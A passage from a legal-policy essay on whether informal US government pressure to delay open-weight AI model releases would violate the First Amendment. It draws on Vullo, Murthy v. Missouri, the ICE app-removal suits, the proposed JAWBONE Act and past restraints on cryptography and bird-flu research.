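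### How broadly to read the decision

According to Lakier, lower courts were divided before *Vullo*. Some asked whether the official meant to coerce, while others also asked whether the recipient could reasonably have resisted the pressure. In a 1984 case from the second group, a Pennsylvania town wrote to a bank asking it to remove billboards from land the bank hoped to develop. The bank complied, and its manager testified that he wanted to stay in the council's "good graces". The Third Circuit found no coercion, partly because the most the council could threaten was proceedings under a zoning ordinance it had not yet drafted.

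Lakier argues that the Court in *Vullo* sided with the first camp. She defines informal censorship as the deliberate use of informal power to evade the First Amendment's limits on formal power. In her view the ban is categorical, so courts should not weigh an official's reasons against the harm to speech. It covers threats and promises of any size, whether or not they succeed. Officials may still criticise and advise as long as they attach no penalty.

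She would also extend the ban to threats of bad publicity. An official could hold a press conference to call a company reckless, but could not offer to cancel it if the company gave in. This would matter for open-weight developers because officials with no legal power over a release can still damage a company's reputation.

Derek Bambauer, another legal scholar, reads the decision more narrowly. Lakier cites his view that the Court disposed of *Vullo* on procedural grounds and did not supply the framework for jawboning cases that commentators had hoped for. The opinion gives him some support. The Court said it was breaking no new ground, and it decided only that the NRA's complaint was plausible. It cited the 1984 billboard ruling, without criticism, as an example of the usual approach. It also quoted an appeals court's doubt that officials violate anyone's rights by trying to embarrass a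 business when they threaten no sanction. Lakier thinks *Vullo* undermines both earlier rulings, but the justices did not say so.

*Vullo* clearly covers veiled threats and offers of leniency from an official with real power over the recipient. Lakier makes a good case for going further, especially because private threats are hard to prove, but lower courts could reject her view on publicity without contradicting *Vullo*'s holding.

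### Three versions of one call

Suppose an American company plans to publish a model's weights on Monday. On Thursday, a senior Commerce Department official whose office handles export licences phones the chief executive. The closest known real event is the administration's 2026 request that OpenAI limit access to GPT-5.6, which was a closed model.

In the first version, the official says government testers got the model to break into a copy of a water utility's control system. She sends the test report, asks the company to wait 60 days while utilities fix the flaw, and says the decision is the company's. This is probably persuasion. Her office has power over the company's exports, but under *Vullo* that power is relevant, not decisive. The report also favors her because it lets the company check the evidence. In *Bantam Books*, the commission gave no reasons for listing a title, so distributors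 had to guess at the legal basis. The executive may still worry about refusing, but the test is how a reasonable person would understand the call. The answer could change if the same official had recently punished another developer for saying no.

In the second version, she makes the same request and then adds, "I see your licence for the Gulf data centre is still on my desk." This is not an explicit threat, but Vullo herself conceded that a threat need not be explicit. In a 2003 case, the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company to object to a religious group's signs and mentioned the "substantial economic benefits" the company earned from its billboards in the borough. The Second Circuit let the group's lawsuit proceed, although the borough president had no direct regulatory authority over the company, and the justices cited that ruling with approval in *Vullo*. The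 Commerce official has more power than he did, so the developer would probably survive a motion to dismiss.

Winning at trial would be harder. The official might show that the executive had asked about the licence first, or that the licence covered the same model, so the test result was relevant to both decisions. Notes of the call would matter, as would what happened to the licence after the company answered.

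In the third version, the official says her department is examining the company's paperwork for old chip shipments and would be less interested if the weights stayed private. This closely resembles the offer Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's. The official's statement would be coercive even if the company had broken the paperwork rules and she never mentioned a penalty. The department may prosecute those violations or settle them on their merits, but it may not offer leniency in exchange for a decision not to publish. If the investigation concerned the model itself, the case would be harder, because a promise about the model's release might be a normal part of a settlement.

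All of this assumes that weights are speech. If they are not, the First Amendment would not forbid even the third call.

### When the official's motive is security

An official who asks a company to hold back weights because they could help someone attack a water system may not object to any viewpoint. Some language in *Vullo* suggests that this matters. The Court begins by condemning attempts to suppress "views that the government disfavors", and it describes viewpoint discrimination as uniquely harmful. A government lawyer could argue that the rule is limited to cases of viewpoint discrimination.

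A good motive probably does not excuse a threat against speech. The test in *Vullo* refers to suppressing speech, and courts had already applied it to officials who wanted to prevent harm. Rhode Island's commission was trying to reduce juvenile crime, and the justices did not weigh that aim against the burden on publishers. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had pressed credit card companies to stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that he blamed for sex trafficking. The Supreme Court relied on that ruling in *Vullo*.

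A security motive could still help the government by making a polite request more believable as a request rather than a threat. Lakier accepts that warnings from national security experts can help companies make better decisions about what to publish, and officials have long given newspapers such advice. A security motive also supports the argument that the official was not targeting speech. The commission and the sheriff objected to what books and advertisements contained, while the Commerce official may object only to what the weights do on a computer.

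Courts would also look at whom the official called. If she pressed a developer that had criticised the administration but ignored a rival about to publish an equally dangerous model, her security explanation would look weak. The NRA made a similar argument about Vullo. It alleged that she wanted Lloyd's to drop every gun group, though there was no sign that the other groups had illegal policies, and that she ignored similar policies sold through other organisations.

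### When a direct ban might be lawful

Under *Vullo*, an official cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly. She might infer that she may do indirectly whatever the government could lawfully do directly. For example, if Congress could require a short delay before developers publish dangerous weights, perhaps she could press a company for the same delay. Jackson's concurrence gives this argument some support. Jackson stressed that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since enforcing any law involves coercion, and that courts must ask how the coercion violated the speaker's rights.

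An official who asks for a delay by phone cannot defend the call by pointing to a law that Congress could have passed but did not, because the call lacks the safeguards that might make a statute requiring the delay constitutional. *Bantam Books* is the best support for this point. Some of the titles on Rhode Island's list may have been obscene, and the state could have prosecuted the people who sold them. The justices objected because the commission had avoided the trials that would have separated obscene books from protected ones.

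If a valid act of Congress already required the delay, the official could phone to warn that publishing on Monday would break the law and that the government would enforce it. *Bantam Books* allows that kind of advice. Under *Vullo*, she still could not enforce the law selectively to punish a critic.

Lakier goes further and says that the ban on informal censorship applies even if the targeted speech turns out to be unprotected. This may not help a developer that cannot prove that weights are speech, because the comparison with obscenity is weak. An obscene book is still a form of expression, and Rhode Island's list probably mixed protected books with unprotected ones, whereas a demand that covers only weights might affect no protected speech. The developer would do better to argue that the official's demand was broad enough to cover the paper and source code as well. That argument is stronger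 against an official who asks a company to "hold the release" than against one who asks it to hold back only the weights.

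## Murthy v. Missouri and the app-removal suits: who can sue

The rule in *Vullo* helps a developer only if a court will hear its case. Less than a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court threw out an order against federal officials in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because none of the plaintiffs had standing to ask for it. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. Two later lawsuits, over phone apps and a Facebook group that tracked immigration agents, have tested what plaintiffs must show to establish standing. All three cases concern posts and apps, so applying them to model weights is again an inference.

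### What officials asked of the platforms

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were already removing some false claims about COVID-19 in 2020. In 2021, Biden White House officials pressed them to do more. The officials questioned Facebook closely about its policies, pushed it to suppress certain content and sometimes suggested new rules. One official, annoyed that a post was still up, said that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another wrote that the White House was considering "our options on what to do about it". White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of antitrust reform and changes to Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what their users post.

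Other agencies were milder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged examples of misinformation and checked facts when platforms asked. The FBI warned of foreign influence campaigns before elections. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of false election claims, usually with a note that the agency would neither reward nor punish a company for its response.

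Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued in 2022. The users were three doctors, the owner of a news website and Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist who opposed mask and vaccine mandates. On 4 July 2023, a federal trial judge in Louisiana ordered officials from the White House and several agencies to stop encouraging platforms "in any manner" to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Louisiana, narrowed the order to coercion and "significant encouragement", but still applied it to all social media companies and all topics. The Supreme Court paused the order and then reversed it by six votes to three.

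### What the plaintiffs could not show

The plaintiffs in Murthy had difficulty establishing standing because they were suing the government over posts that the platforms had removed. They also wanted an order against future pressure, so past harm was not enough. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's speech in response to the actions of at least one government defendant.

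The plaintiffs' main difficulty was traceability, the link between an official's conduct and their injury. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts. Facebook announced stricter COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it, and platforms sometimes told the White House that a post it had flagged broke no rule. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned that a long pressure campaign probably explained the platforms' decisions at least in part. The Supreme Court instead required a plaintiff to show that one of the officials had pressed a particular platform to restrict a particular subject, and that the platform had only afterwards suppressed the plaintiff's speech on that subject.

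Most of the plaintiffs' evidence fell well short of this. One doctor complained about LinkedIn, but nothing in the record showed that the White House had ever contacted LinkedIn. Louisiana could not say when Facebook had limited a state legislator's post, so it could not show that the CDC had spoken to Facebook first. The justices also said that many of the trial judge's findings appeared to be wrong. For example, he had described a Twitter process for White House "censorship requests", but the record showed that Twitter had told an official about a portal for flagging problems like an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

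Hines came closest to showing that government pressure had led a platform to restrict her. In 2021 a White House official suggested that Facebook stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. Facebook replied that it had already stopped recommending all health groups, and about three months later it deleted one of Hines's health groups. The justices thought this a weak link, because Facebook had apparently acted on its own and the official had asked about recommendations, not deletions. They gave more weight to a CDC warning about unproven vaccine side effects. Over a year after that warning, Facebook restricted Hines for posting an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers. The CDC had not listed that condition, but the article at least made the same kind of claim.

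The justices assumed that Hines had linked some past restriction to the government, but she also had to show a risk of future injury. When she joined the suit in August 2022, the pressure had mostly stopped. The CDC had ended its meetings with the platforms in March, and CISA had stopped forwarding reports by midyear. The last private White House exchange in the record was about monthly reports on popular vaccine posts, which Facebook had offered to discontinue.

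Hines replied that Facebook was still applying rules it had adopted under pressure. The justices accepted that this might be true but saw a problem with redressability, meaning whether a court order would fix the injury. An order telling officials to stop the pressure would leave Facebook free to keep its rules. Facebook was still restricting Hines's posts in the spring of 2023, while the government was winding down its pandemic work.

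Finally, the plaintiffs claimed a right to listen to people whose posts the platforms had removed. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad", since it would let any user sue over anyone else's censorship. To sue, a listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. The Court had found one in 1972, when professors challenged the government's refusal to admit a foreign scholar they had invited to speak. The *Murthy* plaintiffs named no particular removal that had harmed them as readers.

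### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, would have ruled for Hines. He thought the majority was requiring Hines to trace a specific deleted post to a specific rule, and that rule to a specific government message, which was more than the Court had required in a 2019 case about the census. States in that case feared that a citizenship question would stop some households from responding. They only had to show that people would react predictably, not identify the households. Alito argued that Facebook's reaction was just as predictable, since it had repeatedly tightened its rules after White House complaints, and those rules governed what Hines could post.

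Alito relied heavily on Facebook's internal emails. In the summer of 2021, after President Biden accused the company of "killing people", an employee recommended looking for ways to appear responsive, "given the bigger fish we have to fry with the Administration". Those bigger concerns included a dispute with the European Union over data transfers, which Facebook needed American diplomats to resolve. Facebook changed its rules that August. Alito added that the White House had set no end date for its threats, so Facebook had no reason to feel free of them once the White House's emails became less frequent.

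The majority answered that Hines had not drawn most of these links herself, and that Facebook was restricting her before the White House became involved. Those earlier restrictions are a good reason to doubt that officials caused every later one. But Alito's account of how pressure works on a company with many users is more realistic. Officials seldom need to name a post if they can get the company to change a rule. The new rule then applies to people the officials have never heard of, who will find it very hard to sue under *Murthy*.

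### The settlement

The case returned to Louisiana, and in March 2026 the Justice Department settled it through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from coercing social media companies into removing content, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office says the state can enforce the decree against the federal government.

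Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, called the settlement a huge win for First Amendment rights in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026). But the settlement is narrow. *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle, reports that it lasts ten years and covers five platforms. It protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official accounts. Agencies may still tell a platform that a post is wrong if they attach no threat.

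The decree does not bind the White House, whose officials sent the harshest messages in the record, or the Commerce Department, the agency most likely to call an AI developer about a release. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the officials had coerced the platforms. The Justice Department (2026) settled a related suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, in May.

### Demands that officials announced themselves

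ICEBlock was an iPhone app for reporting sightings of agents from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Apple removed it from the App Store on 2 October 2025. MediaPost's *Trump Admin Battles ICEBlock Creator Over App Store Ouster* reports that Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News the same day, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". She said that Apple had done so and that the app put agents at risk.

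That month Apple also removed Eyes Up, an app for saving and watching videos of ICE activity. Facebook disabled "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", a group that Kassandra Rosado had started in January. In February 2026, Rosado and the company behind Eyes Up sued Bondi and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, in Chicago. Both officials have since lost their jobs, but Reason's *Judge Says DOJ and DHS Likely Coerced Tech Firms To Censor* (2026) reports that the suit has continued against their replacements.

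Judge Jorge Alonso ruled on 17 April that the plaintiffs would probably win. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*, he reasoned that officials had demanded the removals and hinted that Apple and Facebook might be prosecuted if they refused. The Miami Herald quotes him calling the officials' statements "intimations of a threat", though perhaps not direct threats. The two sides could not agree on the wording of an order, so on 5 May the judge based his own on the Seventh Circuit's language in the Backpage case, which *Vullo* had relied on. His *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* requires officials to "take no actions, formal or informal, to demand or pressure Facebook" to suppress Rosado's group. On 4 August he rejected the government's argument that he had no jurisdiction and refused to dismiss the case. He had set 20 November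 as the deadline for gathering evidence.

These plaintiffs had most of what Hines lacked. The officials had said publicly which company they contacted and what they wanted removed. Neither company had a record of objecting to the app or the group beforehand, and the Indiana Lawyer quotes Colin McDonell, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, as saying that Apple and Facebook "had no problem" with them until the government stepped in. Both were still offline when the plaintiffs sued, so the injury was ongoing. The order may not bring them back, however, because it leaves that decision to the two companies.

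The suit that ICEBlock's creator, Joshua Aaron, filed in Washington, DC, in December 2025 has moved more slowly. The government moved to dismiss it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* reports the government's argument that Aaron had identified no comment that anyone could reasonably understand as a threat. In April the government also argued, in *Defendants' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2026), that he lacked standing to bring a coercion claim against the Attorney General. Aaron answers that Bondi announced the demand herself and presented the removal as Apple's compliance. As of June 2026 there was no known ruling on the motion.

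Even if Aaron wins, his case and Rosado's will mostly help people censored by officials who publicly take credit for it. If Bondi had made the same demand by phone and said nothing on television, Apple might still have removed the app, and Aaron would have had to guess why. *Murthy* gives careful officials a reason to keep their requests private, and Alito warned that a coercive campaign could escape the courts if officials carried it out "with enough sophistication".

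### Who could sue over a model

A developer can show standing most easily when the official calls it directly. Suppose the Commerce Department official from the earlier example asks a company to hold back a model's weights, then mentions the company's pending export licence. The company knows who called and what she said. If it cancels Monday's release, it has lost the chance to publish, and it does not have to guess at a third party's motives. It would still have to show that the call caused the cancellation. If its own safety team had already advised waiting, the government would argue that the company had used its own judgement, as Facebook had.

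Timing could defeat the suit anyway. If the company waits the 60 days she asked for and then publishes, it can no longer get an order against that delay. It would need evidence that she was likely to call again about its next model. To be safe, it would have to sue during the 60 days, while she was still deciding on its licence.

A second developer that heard about the call and shelved its own release probably could not sue. The *Murthy* plaintiffs said that they now censored themselves, but the Court said that people cannot create standing by harming themselves out of fear of something that is not "certainly impending". One threat might therefore stop several releases while giving only one company standing to sue.

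A small developer that publishes through a host such as Hugging Face is in a weaker position. There is no publicly known case of an American official pressing a model host to remove weights, though some proposals would target hosts of Chinese models. Suppose an official emails a host about a model that writes malicious software, and the host deletes the files the next day. The host tells the developer that the model broke its rules, and the developer has no reason to suspect the government unless someone leaks the email.

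Even with the email, the developer would have to address the possibility that the host removed the model for its own reasons, since a host may not want malicious software on its site whatever officials think. The developer's best evidence would be that the host had known about the model for months and left it up, or that it kept similar models nobody had complained about. The developer would have a much harder case if the host responded by banning all models with strong hacking capabilities. Like Hines, it would then be asking for an order against officials while the host remained free to keep its new rule. Posting the files elsewhere would reduce the developer's loss but probably not eliminate it, because the developer would still have lost its main audience.

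The host could sue on its own behalf. It would know about the email, and Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Vullo* suggests that pressure on a distributor is the clearest kind of case. If the developer were a Chinese laboratory with no First Amendment rights, the host might be the only party with a realistic claim.

A researcher who had planned to download the model would have to rely on the right to listen, and after *Murthy* general curiosity would not be enough. A researcher who had agreed with the developer to test the model's safeguards, or who was halfway through a study of its weights, would be more like the professors in the 1972 case. She would still have to prove that an official caused the removal.

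This limit matters more for weights than for social media posts. People cannot read weights, so the best free-speech argument for protecting them may rest on what users do with the model, and most users lack standing under *Murthy*. A developer or host could try to assert its users' rights in its own suit, as the Supreme Court let booksellers do for their customers in 1988. All of these claims would fail if courts decided that the First Amendment protects neither publishing weights nor obtaining them.

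### Why the companies seldom sue

Apple and Facebook know best what officials said to them in October 2025, but neither is a party to the Chicago suit, as Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for 'Coercing' the Suppression of ICE Videos* notes. One app or group is worth very little to a company of that size, and a quarrel with the Justice Department could be expensive. Alito made the same point about Facebook's position in 2021, when it depended on Section 230, feared an antitrust suit that Mark Zuckerberg had called an "existential" threat, and needed Washington's help in Europe. He thought such concerns made internet platforms far more vulnerable to government pressure than newspapers.

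Large AI developers, with their export licences and federal contracts, are in a similar position. A model host depends on fewer federal decisions but, like the Rhode Island booksellers, has little to gain from defending a single item. The developer of a hosted model may care about it far more than the host does, and so may be the only one willing to sue, but is also the least likely to know what happened. In *Testimony of Will Creeley* (2025), the legal director of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), the free-speech group representing Rosado, told senators that only the government and the platforms know about the pressure, and that usually neither wants to disclose it.

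Delay can also deter lawsuits. Judge Alonso issued his order less than three months after the complaint, which is fast for a federal court, but the Facebook group had been offline for about seven months by then. A developer that waited that long might find that other companies had already published better models, leaving it little reason to continue the suit.

### Damages against federal officials

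A suit for damages would avoid several of the problems in *Murthy*. Barrett noted that if the plaintiffs had sought compensation, tracing their past injuries to the officials would have been "the whole ball game". They would not have needed to predict what Facebook or the White House would do next. EFF's account of the ruling draws the same distinction.

But federal officials seldom face such suits. Vullo worked for New York, and an 1871 law lets people seek damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. Congress has passed no equivalent for federal officials. The Supreme Court allowed a few damages claims without a statute in the 1970s and has since refused to extend them. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it held that a person could not seek damages from a Border Patrol agent for First Amendment retaliation. Creeley told senators that this removes "a powerful deterrent".

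Together with *Murthy*, this leaves a large gap in a developer's remedies when a federal official gets a release cancelled with a single threat. The developer could not recover its losses from the official. It might also fail to get a court order against the official, because it could not show that the official would repeat the threat. The developer could seek damages from a state official, but it would have to overcome the qualified immunity that protected Vullo.

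### What the JAWBONE Act would change

On 11 June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a bill to close this gap. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would make it unlawful for federal agencies and officials to coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, an online service or a provider of an AI system into changing what it carries or produces. Anyone harmed, including the person whose material was removed, could sue for compensation and legal costs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* lists supporters ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Tax Reform. LegiScan's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) listed the bill as in committee in August. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

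The bill defines coercion as taking a harmful action, threatening one or implying that one is possible. Courts would have to consider most of the factors from *Vullo* and several new ones, such as whether the official said the request had no legal force and whether the recipient broke its own policies to comply. If the government asked a court to dismiss a case for lack of standing, the judge could first give the plaintiff up to 30 days to gather evidence, and up to 30 more for good cause. A small developer that already had enough reason to sue could use that time to obtain the official's emails to a host.

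Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, calls the bill a significant step, though not a cure, and stresses that a plaintiff could win even if the official's attempt failed. That may be too optimistic, because Congress can create a right to sue but cannot waive the constitutional requirement of a concrete injury. A developer that ignored a threat and published on time might struggle to show one. The bill would also do less to deter individual officials than its damages provision suggests, because the government would pay any judgment unless a court found that the official had acted in a "willful and wanton manner".

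It is unclear how far the bill would protect open-weight releases. A website that hosts models would probably count as an online service, and removing files from it is one of the actions the bill covers. But the bill protects only "information", which it defines as lawful expression protected by the First Amendment, so a developer would still have to prove that weights are speech. The developer would have a better claim if the host had deleted the model's whole page, because the page would usually include documentation and source code.

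The bill might not cover a developer at all if an official asks it directly not to publish a model. For AI systems, the bill covers pressure to change the information a system generates or provides, or to limit certain people's interaction with it. That describes an official who wants a chatbot to stop answering a question, but it fits less well when an official wants a company not to release a model's weights. The company could still argue that withholding the weights limits people's interaction with the model.

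The bill's disclosure rules are broader, covering requests about "any other information" that a service distributes, whether or not the First Amendment protects it. Agencies would have to log many of their communications with online services and AI providers in a central portal, and Calvert says the public could search summaries on a website. A request to remove weights might appear in the log even if the developer had no right to sue over it. But the log would leave out properly classified information, and an official worried about a model's hacking or weapons capabilities might well classify the part of the message that explains the concern.

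## Voluntary restraint in cryptography and bird flu research

Scientists have sometimes held back work because the US government asked them to, even when it was unclear whether a court would have forced them to. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, tried to slow the spread of academic research on encryption. In 2011 the government asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu. Neither dispute reached an American court. Both concerned papers, so any conclusion about model weights is an inference.

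### The letter to the IEEE

Until 1976, the NSA had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of a system that lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified but accepted that the two men had worked it out without secret material.

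In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell. He warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under federal laws, including those on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted alone, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

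The letter still frightened people, though the government prosecuted nobody. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him, but that it could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students present their papers, because the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October, Hellman presented the papers while the students stood on stage. At MIT, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented RSA, an encryption method that now protects much of the internet. USACM (1994), the policy committee of a computer scientists' association, reports that the three stopped distributing their paper while lawyers reviewed the matter, then resumed.

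The legal threat was weaker than it looked. In May 1978, long before the courts ruled on encryption code, Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on private researchers' cryptographic ideas. Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that this advice was internal and did not bind the government. The rules could still be very effective when departments with real authority invoked them. In August 1982, Pierce reports, the State, Commerce and Defense Departments threatened sanctions to force the removal of more than 100 unclassified papers from an engineering symposium in San Diego.

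### Adleman's grant

The NSA also sought influence over cryptography research through its funding. In 1975 it claimed that it alone could fund such research, and that grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that pays for basic research, were therefore illegal. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for this claim, but in 1977 the foundation agreed to send the NSA its cryptography proposals for review. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the foundation kept the final decision and said it would not accept a negative recommendation without reasons.

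Reviewing proposals was a poor way to spot dangerous results. The NSA had approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, his proposal was too general for the NSA to see the threat.

On 14 August 1980 an NSF official telephoned Adleman to say the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal because of an "interagency matter". The next day Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called to say his agency wanted to fund the work instead. Adleman refused because he worried that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

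Inman told *Science* that he was starting a grants programme and that proposals from Adleman and Rivest looked like good ones to start with. But Wallerstein reports that Inman's agency had also told the foundation that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, so Adleman had good reason to suspect that the offer came with limits on publication.

After the press reported the dispute, the foundation approved Adleman's grant on 9 December. The award letter required him to report any results that might need classification and to hold them back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the foundation agreed on different wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981. The delay may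 have done him little harm, since he had applied a year early by mistake.

The National Science Foundation had more freedom to set terms for research it paid for than the NSA had to restrain private work. Even so, Adleman and MIT could push back because the foundation wanted to keep funding the field and the researchers had public support. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the White House eventually decided that both agencies would fund cryptography.

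### A review that authors could ignore

The government could also impose secrecy on patent applications. In 1978 the Patent Office told George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had invented an encryption device, that he could go to prison for describing it to anyone but federal agents. It lifted the secrecy order within months, after public protests. Inman said the order was a mistake because the material had already appeared in print, and that Davida would not have faced one if he had published in a journal. Secrecy orders were the government's clearest power, so researchers who wanted to avoid them had a reason to publish first, much as a developer today can avoid an export licence by posting weights publicly.

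Inman wanted Congress to close this gap with a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government classify private work on nuclear weapons. His proposal was "dead on arrival", in the words of the NSA's history. In a 1979 speech he warned that the agency would seek legal limits on publication unless someone found a satisfactory alternative. At his request the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

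The group considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge the need for secrecy. It recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but would not have to follow the panel's advice either. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would become a first step towards a compulsory one.

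Wallerstein found that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce calls the system a failure and quotes a claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That seems too harsh, because Wallerstein describes a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. But submitting a paper was a small burden on an author, and the figures don't show how many would have obeyed a serious request.

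In April 1982, the MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* said that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it themselves. A court applying *Vullo* might treat this as a prediction about legislation, which Inman could not pass on his own. His warning would look more like a threat if he had linked it to a particular paper or grant.

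The two-year trial was still running 14 years later. USACM reports that some authors had withheld papers at the agency's request and others had made small changes, but that such requests were rare and had no lasting chilling effect. The National Research Council says the same but cites the USACM report, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither account would capture papers that researchers never wrote.

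Inman recalled that the system lasted a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, so it probably lost its importance well before it formally ended. The review had depended on a small group of academics, and once banks, software companies and hobbyists also needed encryption, the NSA could no longer reach most of the people who might publish.

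### The Xerox paper

By 1989, Ralph Merkle, one of the students who had stood silently on stage in 1977, was working for Xerox. He wrote a paper on encryption software that ran quickly on ordinary computers, and Xerox submitted it to the government while seeking an export licence for a program. Executives said the NSA told them it preferred that Xerox not publish the paper, and the company held it back.

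John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, already had a copy from one of the paper's reviewers. In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) wrote that Merkle had called him that day with news of Xerox's decision. He posted the paper's full text on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He pointed out that no law barred publication and that he sold nothing to the NSA. He also offered printed copies for $10 and claimed the export exemption for published information. The paper went to more than 8,000 sites, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989).

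The evidence for a request is good, but little supports the claim that the NSA made a threat. Gilmore reported second-hand that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox, but a Xerox vice president told Markoff that the company had made a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper. She added that it approved about 93 percent of the papers it received under the voluntary programme.

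Xerox had a reason to keep a government customer happy, whether or not anyone threatened it, but Gilmore had none and could release the paper without a journal or the company's permission. Merkle told the sites that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done, but neither he nor Xerox could withdraw the paper.

### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and two laboratories wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped pay for both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka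 sent his to *Nature*.

The government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises on research that could be misused. The board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. On 20 December 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services passed this recommendation to the authors and the journals.

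The request had no legal force. Its influence came from the board's scientific reputation, the laboratories' reliance on NIH money, and the prospect of public blame if someone misused the work. Fouchier's team stated its reservations but agreed to comply. The journals held the papers while they considered the request, and their editors wanted the government to give public health researchers a way to obtain the missing details.

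In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. The pause covered new experiments and did not settle whether the journals should publish the finished papers. The researchers extended the pause and ended it in January 2013, but said that work in the United States or with American funding should wait for the government's new rules.

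The restraint on publication ended sooner. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, most of them flu specialists, favoured eventual publication in full. They concluded that nobody could quickly build a system for sharing the details only with selected researchers, because someone would have to decide who qualified in many countries and keep the information from spreading further.

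Fouchier and Kawaoka also revised their papers. Fouchier clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it. On 30 March the advisory board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It said the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

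The one formal obstacle Fouchier faced came from his own government, when Dutch officials said he needed an export licence to send the revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the American request had delayed them by roughly four and six months respectively.

### Why developers of open models are harder to restrain

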